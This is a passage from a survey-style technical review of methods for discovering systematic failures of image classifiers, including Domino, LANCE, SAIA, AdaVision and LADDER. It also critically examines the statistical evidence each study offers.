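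In the minivan results, for four of the five models, the strongest prompt for "pickup" was just "front view of minivan in front of sunny people", with no size or colour. It reduced the ResNet-50's median probability for "minivan" to about 0.40. However, the images from this prompt often had no people. Similarly, the generator usually produced a well-lit scene for "lightning". The model may well have a weakness on these images, but the prompt describes it poorly.

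Metzen and colleagues also used the method to check two classifiers for the kind of racist error Google Photos made in 2015, when it labelled Black people as gorillas. They tested 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background. On some slices, as many as 25% of the images of people scored higher for "ape" than for "homo". The highest-risk slices were mostly older African men for one model and young Arab women for the other. The comparison ignored all the models' other classes, so the models would not necessarily have labelled these images "ape". *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024), a follow-up on object detectors, kept both the specified conditions and the median, with nine images per scene.

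### Using the results to choose the next test

Testing a fixed list uses as many images for easy conditions as for hard ones. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, instead use the results so far to choose what to generate next. Their method follows Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the lowest or highest value of something that takes a lot of resources to measure. It needs a surrogate model, which uses little computation to predict the results of tests not yet run, and a rule for picking the next test from those predictions.

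The target model was a dog detector built from a ViT-B/16 by adding up its probabilities for ImageNet's 119 dog breeds. It was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet's validation images. The grid combined four kinds of weather, seven locations, two times of day, eight colours and three viewpoints. Removing impossible combinations, such as a sunny night, left 1,032.

The surrogate model represents a combination $z$ as 24 zeros and ones, one for each value in the grid, and predicts the detector's accuracy as a weighted sum:

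$$\hat a(z)=w_0+\sum_{j=1}^{24} w_j z_j.$$

Le Coz and colleagues fit the weights with the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. The lasso was the best of the four surrogates they tried when they had few results to learn from. The search begins with ten random combinations, then repeatedly picks a new one, generates images for it, measures the accuracy and refits the weights.

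They based the rule for picking on expected improvement. If $a^*$ is the lowest accuracy found so far, the expected improvement from testing $z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\;a^*-a(z))].$$

An unfamiliar combination can score well on this even if its predicted accuracy is fairly high, because the prediction is uncertain and the true accuracy might be very low. This encourages exploration. But an ordinary lasso predicts a single number without any uncertainty, so the rule amounts to testing whichever combination has the lowest predicted accuracy. The ten random starts are then the only deliberate exploration.

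To measure the saving, Le Coz and colleagues first tested the whole grid with 50 usable images per combination. This took about 200 hours on one V100 GPU, partly because they used CLIP to discard images that didn't match the prompt and sometimes had to generate hundreds to keep 50. They then simulated different searches using the stored results. The adaptive search found all 103 of the worst combinations (the lowest tenth by accuracy) after testing about 300 combinations according to one of their plots, or about 40% of the grid according to their text. It therefore needed 15,000 to 21,000 usable images instead of 51,600, or 60–70% fewer. A random choice of 300 combinations would contain about 30 of the 103.

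A developer could not count on the full saving. Le Coz and colleagues knew that the search had found everything because they had already tested the full grid. A developer without those results would have no clear point at which to stop searching.

They also found that combinatorial testing was not much better than random selection at finding the worst combinations. This is unsurprising, since it spreads the tests evenly and ignores the results. One of their comparisons looks mistaken. They say that strength three selected 61 combinations, but eight colours, six outdoor locations and four kinds of weather make 192 trios, and each prompt can contain only one of these, so strength three would need at least 192 prompts. A list of 61 is about the right length for strength two, where the minimum is 56. The comparison at 61 tests therefore probably used a weaker form of combinatorial testing than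 the one PromptAttack used.

A more serious concern is that the saving may disappear when conditions interact, because the weighted sum has terms only for separate values, not for combinations. If orange paint is harmless except on a small minivan in a snowy forest, the average accuracy for orange minivans barely falls, and the surrogate has very little evidence of the failure. The weighted sum worked for dogs, and a random forest, which can represent interactions, did about equally well. This suggests that the dog failures were mostly simple ones, so the snowplow would be a harder test.

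Later searches often use a Gaussian process as the surrogate. This is a statistical model that predicts a score $\mu(x)$ for each untested input together with an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which is smaller close to inputs that someone has already tested. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, treat an input as a possible failure if

$$\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\;\ge\;\lambda,$$

where a higher score means a worse error and $\lambda$ is the threshold for failure. A larger $\beta$ makes the search try more inputs about which it knows little. They tested generative models on reasoning, safety and classification, and found failures at two to five times the rate of other methods that use a language model to write the tests. Their surrogate also learns from the results of earlier models before the search begins. That could help with image classifiers too, as three of the five in the minivan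 experiment had the same strongest "snowplow" prompt. But Metzen and colleagues note that the slices they found differed considerably between models overall, so results from one classifier could also mislead a search on the next.

### When a fixed list is better

If there is enough compute to test the whole grid, there is little reason to search it adaptively. For the dog detector, the adaptive search would have saved about 120 to 140 hours on a single GPU, but it would not have shown whether it had missed anything.

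A fixed list is also better when the failures have no common pattern. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested this on a classifier of coloured digits whose training data left out every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random digit-colour pairs. A language model chose the tests, and a Gaussian process sometimes overrode its choice. This search did much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the gaps were random. After a few blue and red 7s fail, the search can predict that a green 7 will fail too, but finding one random gap doesn't help it find the next.

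Martin and colleagues searched 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background, cloud cover and time of day for failures of an aircraft detector. The search found far fewer failures without the overrides, and they attribute this to too little exploration. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same weakness and might miss a combination that is hard for different reasons from the rest.

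A fixed list also makes it easier to compare models. PromptAttack used the same images for all five classifiers and every wrong label. An adaptive search picks images that expose one model's weaknesses, so a second model will tend to look better on them even if it is no better overall. Such a search also skews averages. Le Coz and colleagues report the detector's average accuracy for each colour, location and so on over 300 combinations that the search picked for their low predicted accuracy. The averages over the full grid are probably higher.

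An adaptive search also tends to favor prompts that the generator renders badly, because bad images lower the measured accuracy just as the vision model's real failures do. When Le Coz and colleagues asked for a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night, nearly all the images were cartoons. The problem disappeared when they replaced "raining" with "snowing". A fixed list would include such prompts too, but testing it would not lead to more of them.

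Neither approach can find a condition that isn't on the list. For example, an expert choosing fifteen backgrounds for crayfish could easily leave out a net.

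## Language models that propose and revise the conditions

A language model asked where crayfish are found might well mention a net, even if no expert had listed one as a condition to test. It can also use the results of one test to write the next condition.

Researchers use language models in these searches to brainstorm conditions before any testing, to rewrite the captions of existing photographs, and to run a loop of proposal, test and revision. Brainstorming needs only a prompt. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model for every reason a vision model might fail at a named task, much as Gao and colleagues did for stop signs. The list takes seconds to produce, but it depends only on the task, so two classifiers with different weaknesses get the same one.

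### Rewriting the caption of a photograph

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, used a captioner to describe a photograph, a language model to change one element of the description, and an image editor to alter the photograph to match. They then compared the target model's predictions on the two pictures. The language model made five kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Before | After |
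|---|---|---|
| Subject | a man walking a dog | a woman walking a dog |
| Object | a man walking a dog | a man walking a horse |
| Background or weather | a man walking a dog | a man walking a dog in the rain |
| Adjective | a man walking a brown dog | a man walking a black dog |
| Domain | a photo of a man | a painting of a man |

Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 examples and fine-tuned the smaller LLaMA-7B on them to change one thing at a time in a caption. The fine-tuned model made the requested kind of change in 89% of the 500 captions they checked by hand.

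The editor first finds the noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the original photograph. It then runs Stable Diffusion from that noise with the new caption, reusing some of the internal maps that link each word to a region of the picture. This keeps the layout roughly the same.

Filters remove many of the bad edits. The caption filter drops an edit if the altered words are close in meaning to the class name, since the picture might then no longer show the class. It also drops an edit that means much the same as the original. The image filter uses CLIP's image encoder $E_I$ and text encoder $E_T$. If an edit turns photograph $x$ with caption $c$ into $x'$ with caption $c'$, the filter computes

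$$\cos\big(E_I(x')-E_I(x),\;E_T(c')-E_T(c)\big).$$

A high value means the picture changed in the same direction as the words. (Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as 1 minus this cosine and keep images that score above a threshold. That would keep the worst edits, so it is presumably a slip.) The edited picture must also be closer to the new caption than to the old one.

They started from the 750 validation photographs of 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers tend to recognise by their surroundings, and ended up with 781 edited images. For comparison, they made another set by replacing a random word in the caption. Each model labelled these shares of the images correctly:

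| Target model | Original photographs | Random word replaced | Language model's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The language model's edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Passing the photographs through the generator without changing the caption moved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the generator's reconstruction does not explain the drop.

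Edited images that no longer show the labeled class might explain a good part of the drop in accuracy. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% no longer show the class, a model that is right 80% of the time could lose about 4 percentage points on those images alone. In one case, the editor replaced a typewriter with a stapler, which removed the space bar that the model had to recognize. The mix of classes also changed. The edited set has more swimming caps than hockey pucks, and the edited swimming caps were among the hardest images for every model.

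To find patterns within a class, Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and looked for the groups that most changed the ResNet-50's confidence in the true label. Its confidence in "dog sled" fell when schnauzers replaced the huskies in front of the sled. The researchers suggest that few schnauzers pull sleds in the training photographs. But confidence also fell with other popular sled-dog breeds, so rarity may not be the only reason, and side effects of the editing could have contributed. For "seat belt", confidence depended on the type of vehicle, even though this is barely visible in the pictures.

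These findings are based on the absolute change in the model's confidence, so a group of edits also ranks high if it makes the model more confident. The seat-belt result shows that the vehicle affects the model's confidence, but not that any particular vehicle makes the model fail.

Prabhu and colleagues did follow up one finding, that turning photographs of sunglasses into paintings had a large effect. They tried the same change on all 15 classes, and the ResNet-50's accuracy fell on all but one. The language model didn't choose this follow-up. It never receives the target model's predictions, so it can't use the dog-sled result to propose tests of the harness or the snow.

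### Agents that run their own tests

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) closed that gap with MAIA, which gives GPT-4V a set of tools. GPT-4V writes short Python programs that can generate images from a prompt, edit an image, fetch the 15 ImageNet validation images with the highest scores, and run the target model on any of these. It receives the results and writes the next program. To limit confirmation bias, it can have a fresh copy of GPT-4V that hasn't been given the earlier hypotheses describe the images.

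MAIA was built mainly to explain what single neurons respond to, but it was also told to find settings in which a ResNet-152 gives a class an unusually low probability. According to the MAIA paper, this "surfaces only broad failure categories". For some classes, such as flagpoles, MAIA found no difference between settings. The paper also reports that MAIA still needs a person to keep it from drawing conclusions from small samples. Later agents may have the same problem. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts over 25 rounds, and the agent's instructions recommend one to three prompts or edits per experiment.

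SAIA, from *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, adds a test that the agent must pass before it can stop. Once the agent reaches a conclusion, another language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for images that should score low. If the average scores are too close together, the agent receives the images and scores and starts another round. In one run, the agent first concluded that a detector recognised teddy bears by their "educational settings". In the test, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent revised the condition. The agent can run for up to ten rounds, which cost about $3, but it usually stops after two to four.

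SAIA's developers tested it on 130 detectors with planted flaws. Each combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a condition, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the condition is missing. GPT-4 then judged whether SAIA's description of the flaw or a competitor's was closer to the truth. For strong flaws, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the competitor, where 50% would be a tie.

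The advantage was larger on detectors with two planted conditions. When both conditions had to be present, as with a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, and a MAIA-style agent with the same tools found both in none. When either condition was enough, SAIA found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stops looking after finding one condition that predicts the scores.

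The agent looks for anything that changes the score, not only systematic failures. CLIP's similarity score for the word "teacher" averaged 0.22 on generated images set in classrooms and 0.17 on those set elsewhere. This difference may not change any labels, because labels also depend on the scores for other words, which the test did not use. An agent for finding systematic failures would need to compare error rates instead. Another option is to train the language model to cause errors in the vision model, as Liu and colleagues did with AuditDM.

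### Searching a tree of features

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, combine a list written by experts with conditions suggested by a vision-language model. Their tool, SeFaR, starts from a requirement in two parts, such as "if a vehicle is close ahead in the same lane, the car does not accelerate". Call the first part $\phi_x$ and the second $\phi_y$. SeFaR takes images on which the target model $N$ meets the requirement, changes a feature $f$ that should be irrelevant, and checks whether the edited image $x'=\Delta(x,f)$ still satisfies

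$$\phi_x(x')\Rightarrow\phi_y(N(x')).$$

An expert arranges the irrelevant features in trees. For example, the vehicle ahead can branch into type and colour. Type then branches into truck, bus and sedan, and colour branches into black, green and blue. Any branch can end in a blank for features the expert didn't think of.

The search begins near the top of a tree. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, makes ten versions of each of 100 images, changing only one part, such as the vehicle ahead. A vision-language model compares each version that causes a failure with its original and lists what changed. SeFaR groups phrases that mean the same thing, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and takes the most common groups as failure hypotheses. In the next round, it edits the original images again to test these hypotheses one at a time. It drops features that cause no failures and moves further down the tree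 from those that do. SeFaR found "teal", a colour missing from the expert's tree, this way.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving model trained in a simulator, an obstacle detector for a NASA rover, and a model that finds large rocks in images from Mars. Every original image passed, so the failures below appeared only after editing:

| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
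| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle turned green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle turned blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle replaced by a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle replaced by a green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect large rocks | Dust storm | 2.4% |

The extra round of testing is necessary because a vehicle color can appear in many of the descriptions without being the main cause of failure. Blue appeared in the descriptions for 69% of the image pairs in that group, but when SeFaR turned the vehicles blue on purpose, only 11.3% of the tests failed, far fewer than for green. Presumably the editor often picks blue when told to change a vehicle, so blue is common among both failures and successes.

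Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combining changes amplifies the model's weakness, but their figures give little support for this. If lighting and the traffic-light pole caused failures independently, changing both would make $1-(0.709\times0.733)$, or 48%, of the tests fail, close to the 51.3% they found. A green truck also caused fewer failures than a green vehicle of any type.

Mozumder and colleagues' classifiers judged that 93.4% of the edited images still met the first part of the requirement. In the rest, the model may have had no reason to behave as the requirement demands. They also edited only images that the model had passed, which made the baseline failure rate zero. Borderline images that would fail after any small change were therefore counted as failures caused by the feature. An edit that changes nothing important, or a plain reconstruction like the one in LANCE, would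 have shown how many there were. Editing does not always cause failures, since new backgrounds caused none for four of the driving requirements. The overall failure rate of 16.3% leaves those cases out, so it overestimates the rate across all the features they tried.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

SeFaR doesn't compare the vision-language model's suggestions with random features or a fixed list, so its results can't show whether the suggestions found more failures than a longer expert list would have.

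LANCE comes closest to a fair comparison, and the language model's edits lowered accuracy more than random words on all four target models. The gaps between the two sets are 4.8 percentage points for the ResNet-50, 4.6 for ConvNeXt, 2.9 for ViT-B and 1.9 for CLIP. Prabhu and colleagues don't give the size of the random-word set, but the eight accuracies they report for it all work out to whole numbers of images if it had 387, about half as many as the language model's set. The gaps would then have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so they are only weak evidence for the language model.

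The evidence for the language model's edits is weaker if we count a prediction as correct whenever the true label is among the top five. Random words then lowered accuracy more than the language model's edits did, both for the ResNet-50 (3.6 points against 2.9) and for CLIP (3.5 against 2.6). The "random" words also came from a small language model that fills in blanks, so they were fairly sensible replacements. A drop in average accuracy shows that the edited images are hard, but not that they contain more systematic failures.

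The tests of SAIA measure whether revising a hypothesis works better than starting again. SAIA did slightly better than the best of ten independent MAIA-style runs, even though it probably generated fewer images than those runs combined, since it usually stops early. But both used the same language model, so the result does not show that a language model works better than a list.

Revision doesn't require a language model either. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, which combines the worst conditions found so far and occasionally changes one at random. With the same number of tests, it found many more of the dog detector's worst conditions than random choice, though fewer than the lasso-based search. In the aircraft-detector search by Martin and colleagues, the language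 model needed a Gaussian process to correct its choices.

None of these studies compares a language model with a plain list of conditions by giving both the same number of generated images for the same classifier and counting the failures that recur in a fresh batch. The case for language models therefore rests mostly on their ability to name conditions outside the list. But people still do much of that work, including choosing LANCE's five kinds of change and the upper branches of SeFaR's trees.

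### Proposals that repeat familiar biases

A language model's suggestions come from what people have already written, including a large literature on the biases of image classifiers. SAIA's developers warn that relying on this prior knowledge may narrow the range of hypotheses and lead to confirmation bias. They deliberately gave some detectors flaws that reverse the usual stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. SAIA's descriptions predicted the behaviour of these detectors less accurately than the behaviour of detectors with stereotypical flaws, though the descriptions improved with more rounds.

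SAIA's instructions suggest looking at settings, race, gender, age and lighting, and give a preference for surfboards on beaches as an example. Many of the flaws planted in the benchmark involve settings, gender or age, so it mostly tests whether the agent can find the kinds of flaw it has been told about. Most people would have guessed SAIA's discoveries in real models, such as CLIP recognising teachers by their classrooms and scientists by their laboratories, though these may be new to the literature.

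The SAIA paper also reports that the CLIP text vectors of its hypotheses for each detector had an average similarity of 0.073, compared with 0.094 among the true descriptions of all 130 flaws. The hypotheses therefore vary in wording, but they could still all be familiar ideas.

Well-known failures are a poor test of an agent because it may have memorised them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks, and warns that agreement with published expert findings may reflect memorisation. Similarly, an agent that identifies the background as the cause of failures on Waterbirds may be repeating descriptions of the dataset from its training data. Planted flaws that contradict common expectations are a better test, because an agent that relies on those expectations will get them wrong.

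The image generator can add its own bias. Given SAIA's prompt "a person wearing a tie", the generator nearly always produced a man. On a detector that responded more strongly to ties on men, SAIA needed more rounds when the generator produced mostly men, presumably because it had few pictures of women for comparison.

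## Searching collections of real images with language

Real photographs don't have an image generator's biases, and many developers already have thousands of labeled photographs. Developers can use CLIP to group the misclassified photographs and describe each group in words, or to find new photographs on the web.

### Grouping the errors and naming the groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, sorted a model's labelled test images into groups that look alike and also share one kind of mistake. Their method, also called Domino, turns every image into a CLIP vector $z_i$ and records its true label $y_i$ and predicted label $\hat y_i$. It assumes that each image belongs to one of $k$ hidden groups. Group $j$ contains a share $p_j$ of the images and has a bell-shaped distribution of vectors around a centre, along with its own frequencies of true and predicted labels. Domino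 adjusts all of these to maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels count relative to appearance. At $\gamma=0$, the groups depend only on appearance, so flies on flowers end up together whether or not the model recognised them. At a very large $\gamma$, every fly that the model called a bee ends up in the same group, whatever its surroundings.

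To name a group, Domino averages the CLIP vectors of its images and subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class. If that class is "fly", the subtraction should remove what flies have in common and leave whatever is unusual about the flies in this group. Domino then compares the result with the text vectors of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase, so it can only give descriptions already on the list.

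Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted failures, 984 of them in natural images and the rest in chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted each failure by making one kind of image rare in the training data, tying the class to an irrelevant feature, or giving some of the images wrong labels. They kept only cases in which the model's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In natural images, the name of the slice or a synonym ranked first among the candidate phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure.

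Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the failures, although all of them were large and easy to name. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could make developers feel safer than they should.

A much simpler method, sorting the images by true and predicted label, did better on failures caused by an irrelevant feature. This makes sense for a model that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them. The collapsed lungs it misses will mostly be those without tubes, so a list of the misses is already close to the right slice.

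Language also seems to matter more for naming the groups than for forming them. With trained classifiers, CLIP's vectors were no better for grouping natural images than those of BiT, a model trained without text. Among a group's ten most typical images, the share that belonged to the planted slice was nearly 15 points higher with either model's vectors than with the classifier's internal vectors.

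### One direction for each class

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) looked for a single direction in CLIP space that leads from a class's errors to its successes. For each class, they trained a support vector machine to find a flat boundary between the validation images that the target model got right and those it got wrong. The direction $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and images far on the error side should be the hardest.

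To describe the direction in words, they started with a plain caption such as "a photo of a cat", with text vector $r$, and a list of more specific captions. A caption with vector $c$ gets the score

$$w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert},$$

which measures whether the added words point towards success or failure. For cats in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the lowest-scoring caption described a white cat on grass. The target model also did worse on the test images closest to the low-scoring captions than on those closest to the high-scoring ones. To have enough errors to work with, Jain and colleagues had trained this model on only a fifth of the data.

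They checked the captions on CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. In each broad class, they made one subclass rare during training, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare subclass got the lowest score in 80% of the broad classes, while guessing would have been right in 20%. This was an easy test of naming because the right answer was one of five captions.

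The chest X-ray results are more interesting because nobody had planted the failure. Among patients without fluid around the lungs, the hardest images according to the direction were blurrier and darker than the rest. Many were taken in a position that hospitals use when a patient is too ill to stand. X-rays taken in that position made up 38% of the images in the class but 55% of the model's errors. The published shares imply an error rate of about 18% on these X-rays and 9% on the others.

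The direction is only a rough guide to individual errors. It flagged 28% of the images in this class, but the model got only 13% of the class wrong, so the model must have been right about more than half of the flagged images. The cause of the errors is also uncertain, because X-rays taken in this position differ from the others both in sharpness and in how ill the patients are, and researchers can't change one without the other in an existing collection.

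The method is also limited to one direction per class. If a model fails both on flies on flowers and on flies in the dark, the boundary will either fit both problems imperfectly or miss one. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and leave separating the problems to future work.

### Fetching more images like the failures

Methods that group errors or find directions need a labelled collection that already contains the failure. *FailureAtlas* also objects that these methods inherit the uneven coverage of their test sets. AdaVision, which Gao and colleagues built for testing on LAION-5B, avoids this by fetching new photographs from the web during the search.

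The user begins by typing a phrase such as "stop sign". AdaVision fetches the images whose CLIP vectors are closest to the phrase and runs the target model on them. The user marks a few as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then picks up to three of the on-topic images, favouring those on which the model was confidently wrong, and mixes their vectors into a single vector $q_i$. The next query lies between this vector and the phrase's vector $q_t$:

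$$q=\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_i+\frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_t,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\lambda$ is a random number from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=1$ the query is just the phrase, and at $\lambda=0$ it is just the mixture of images. If the model missed a stop sign partly covered in snow, for example, the next batch will probably contain more snowy signs. The user can then change the phrase to "stop sign in snow".

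To save the user time, AdaVision trains two small classifiers on the marks given so far. One predicts which new images the target model has failed on, and the other predicts which are off-topic. Likely failures go to the top of the list. Both classifiers take less than a second to train, so AdaVision retrains them after every round.

When the user has finished with one phrase, GPT-3 suggests others. AdaVision fills in templates such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}" and collects GPT-3's answers. It then adds the phrases that have produced the most failures so far and prompts GPT-3 with the combined list to get more phrases. Those with the most failures go last because GPT-3 gives more weight to the end of a prompt. Poor suggestions do little harm, since the user decides which ones to try.

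Retrieval works best for everyday scenes. Gao and colleagues expect it to do worse on medical and satellite images, which are less common on the web and less familiar to CLIP. CLIP's search also gets worse as phrases get more complicated, especially if they describe how several objects relate. A search for a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest might return many images that match only part of the description.

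An error rate measured on retrieved images describes the images that CLIP ranks highest for the search phrase, which may be unusually clear examples. It doesn't measure how often the model will fail on, for example, stop signs in snow on actual roads.

### The study with 40 users

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested ViT-H/14, a large image classifier, on bananas and brooms. Another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested the captioner OFA-Huge on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools.

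Each user did one round with the full tool and one with a reduced version, in random order and on different categories. The reduced version still fetched images for a phrase and showed the target model's output, but it did not use earlier failures, sort anything or suggest phrases. Each round lasted 15 or 20 minutes. Users had to find as many failure-prone descriptions as they could, moving on after 8 failures for the detector or 10 for the other models.

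People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the reduced version. The effect sizes were 0.59 for the classifier ($p<0.05$), 0.88 for the detector ($p<0.005$) and 0.97 for the captioner ($p<0.05$). They appear to be measured in standard deviations of the difference between a person's two rounds, so they measure how consistently people improved rather than how many more failures they found. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 users found at least one description that reached the required number of failures, compared with 16 using the reduced version. Twelve users found two or more such descriptions with the full tool, compared with one using the reduced version.

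Some of the failures found are easy to understand. ViT-H/14 labeled a kitchen counter "microwave" when there was no microwave, and labeled a witch's hat "cauldron". The detector missed bicycles and stop signs partly covered in snow.

The study shows that the full tool helps, but not which features are responsible, because the reduced version lacked several at once. Gao and colleagues tested one of these features separately. For 12 broad phrases, they fetched 100 images using the phrase alone and 100 using both the phrase and the earlier failures. The second method found more failures.

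A count of failures is also weaker evidence than an error rate, because someone who collects ten failures for "banana on kitchen countertop" may have viewed 20 images or 200. The tool is also designed to show likely failures first. To show that the description itself predicts errors, someone has to retrieve new images using only that description.

### Testing the descriptions on new images

Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with Domino on six ImageNet classes, using five descriptions per class from each method. They retrieved images from LAION-5B using only the text of each description, then checked the first 50 that matched for each, excluding any that AdaVision's users had already seen. They counted a prediction as a failure only if it named an object that was not in the image.

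They tried two ways of naming Domino's groups. One, much like the original method, chose from phrases written with help from the language model BERT. The other used OFA-Huge to caption the images in a group and chose the caption closest to the group's average.

| Source of the images | ViT-H/14 failures | ResNet-50 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain phrase, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
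| Domino with BERT phrases | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino with OFA captions | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

AdaVision's descriptions led to more than three times as many failures as Domino's on ViT-H/14, and more than twice as many on the ResNet-50, even though AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14. The averages leave out Domino descriptions that made no sense or didn't mention the class. Across both target models, these made up 61.6% of the BERT descriptions and 33.3% of the OFA ones. They included "a photo of setup by banana" and, for the class "lemon", a caption about three oranges and an apple.

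Gao and colleagues conclude that Domino's failure rates are close to the baselines, which is true of the ResNet-50, but on ViT-H/14 Domino's usable descriptions produced five to six times as many failures as the plain phrase. That rate seems ordinary only when compared with the model's 11.47% on ImageNet's validation images, where a stricter rule counts some correct answers as errors. However, almost any specific description might be harder for the model than "a photo of a banana", which brings up very typical bananas. Testing random descriptions would have shown how much of the increase came from Domino's search.

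Domino also had little data. It received only the class's 50 ImageNet validation images, sorted them into 25 candidate groups averaging two images each, and kept the best five groups. At an error rate of 11.47%, ViT-H/14 would have misclassified about six of the 50 images. With so little data, some nonsensical descriptions were to be expected. An earlier human evaluation of slice discovery had also found that groups can overfit to a few misclassified images. More of the OFA captions were unusable for the stronger model (13 of 30 for ViT-H/14, compared with 7 of 30 for the ResNet-50), as one would expect if Domino had too few errors to work with.

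This still fairly represents what happens when a developer has a good model and only a small test set, but it is weak evidence of how Domino would perform on a collection with hundreds of errors per class.

AdaVision also had the advantage that one of its authors ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, which supplied a third of its descriptions. The other four classes had one user each, so the result is weak evidence of how well a typical user would do. AdaVision's users also had the advantage of searching LAION-5B, which later supplied the test images, so their descriptions suited both the collection and CLIP's way of searching it.

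The shared collection probably explains only a small part of the gap. Gao and colleagues also gathered 50 images per AdaVision description from Google Image Search. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of these, compared with 27.4% of a new sample from LAION-5B. They didn't test Domino's descriptions on Google images, but the failure rate there would have to be about three times Domino's rate on LAION-5B to match AdaVision's.

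Some of AdaVision's descriptions wouldn't matter to a developer. At least five of the 30 describe clip art, toys or ornaments, such as "lemon clipart" and "a lot of toy sandals". Classifiers are known to do worse on such renditions, and the baseline phrase specifies a photograph. "Banana on kitchen countertop" is more useful to a developer whose product will be used in kitchens.

### The case for automatic methods

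A person with AdaVision needs about 20 minutes per class, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take more than 300 hours, and they would have to repeat the work for each new model. Results also depend on who does the testing. Of the 40 users, 12 found no description that reached the required number of failures. An automatic method can run on every class and every new version of a model, and someone else can repeat the search exactly. It can also find patterns that few people would think to type, such as the position of a patient during an X-ray.

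Newer automatic methods add a language model. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) translates the target model's internal vectors into CLIP's space and subtracts the average of a class's misclassified images from the average of its correctly classified ones. The resulting direction is much like the one Jain and colleagues find, but LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 closest sentences from image captions or radiology reports, rather than the single best caption. GPT-4o reads these sentences, suggests which features the target model may depend on, and writes descriptions of each feature. LADDER uses the descriptions to sort the images by whether they show the feature, then compares the error rates.

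The target model correctly classified about 98% of X-rays of collapsed lungs when chest tubes were present and 31% when they were absent. Because LADDER reads whole sentences, it can also find relations between objects. In an artificial dataset, it found that a classifier relied on a yellow box being to the left of a red one, which a list of separate features could not express. The language model cost about $28 in total.

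LADDER can also use records that come with an image. In mammogram data, it found that accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest. A search of the images alone would be unlikely to produce a description based on age.

Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER recovered known failures more accurately than Domino on both natural and medical images, with an improvement of about 50% on the medical ones. But LADDER needs text that mentions the relevant feature. On chest X-rays, it did better with real radiology reports than with descriptions written by a model.

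*HiBug2* (2025) has GPT suggest features and tag the images with them, then looks for combinations of tags with high error rates. This is similar to testing a grid of prompts, except that the images already exist. The paper argues that a few wrong tags won't change a slice's average much. That holds if the tagging errors are random, but not if the tagger tends to fail on the same images as the target model. Zhang and colleagues extend automatic searches to single objects within an image.

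It isn't clear that these methods are a large advance over Domino. Konforti and colleagues tested Domino and HiBug2 on ordinary networks with planted flaws. For each planted group, they took the discovered slice that matched it best and measured how many of its images belonged to the group, first among the ten most typical images and then in the whole slice:

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole slice | HiBug2, top ten | HiBug2, whole slice |
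|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| CelebA (faces) | 61% | 49% | 60% | 58% |
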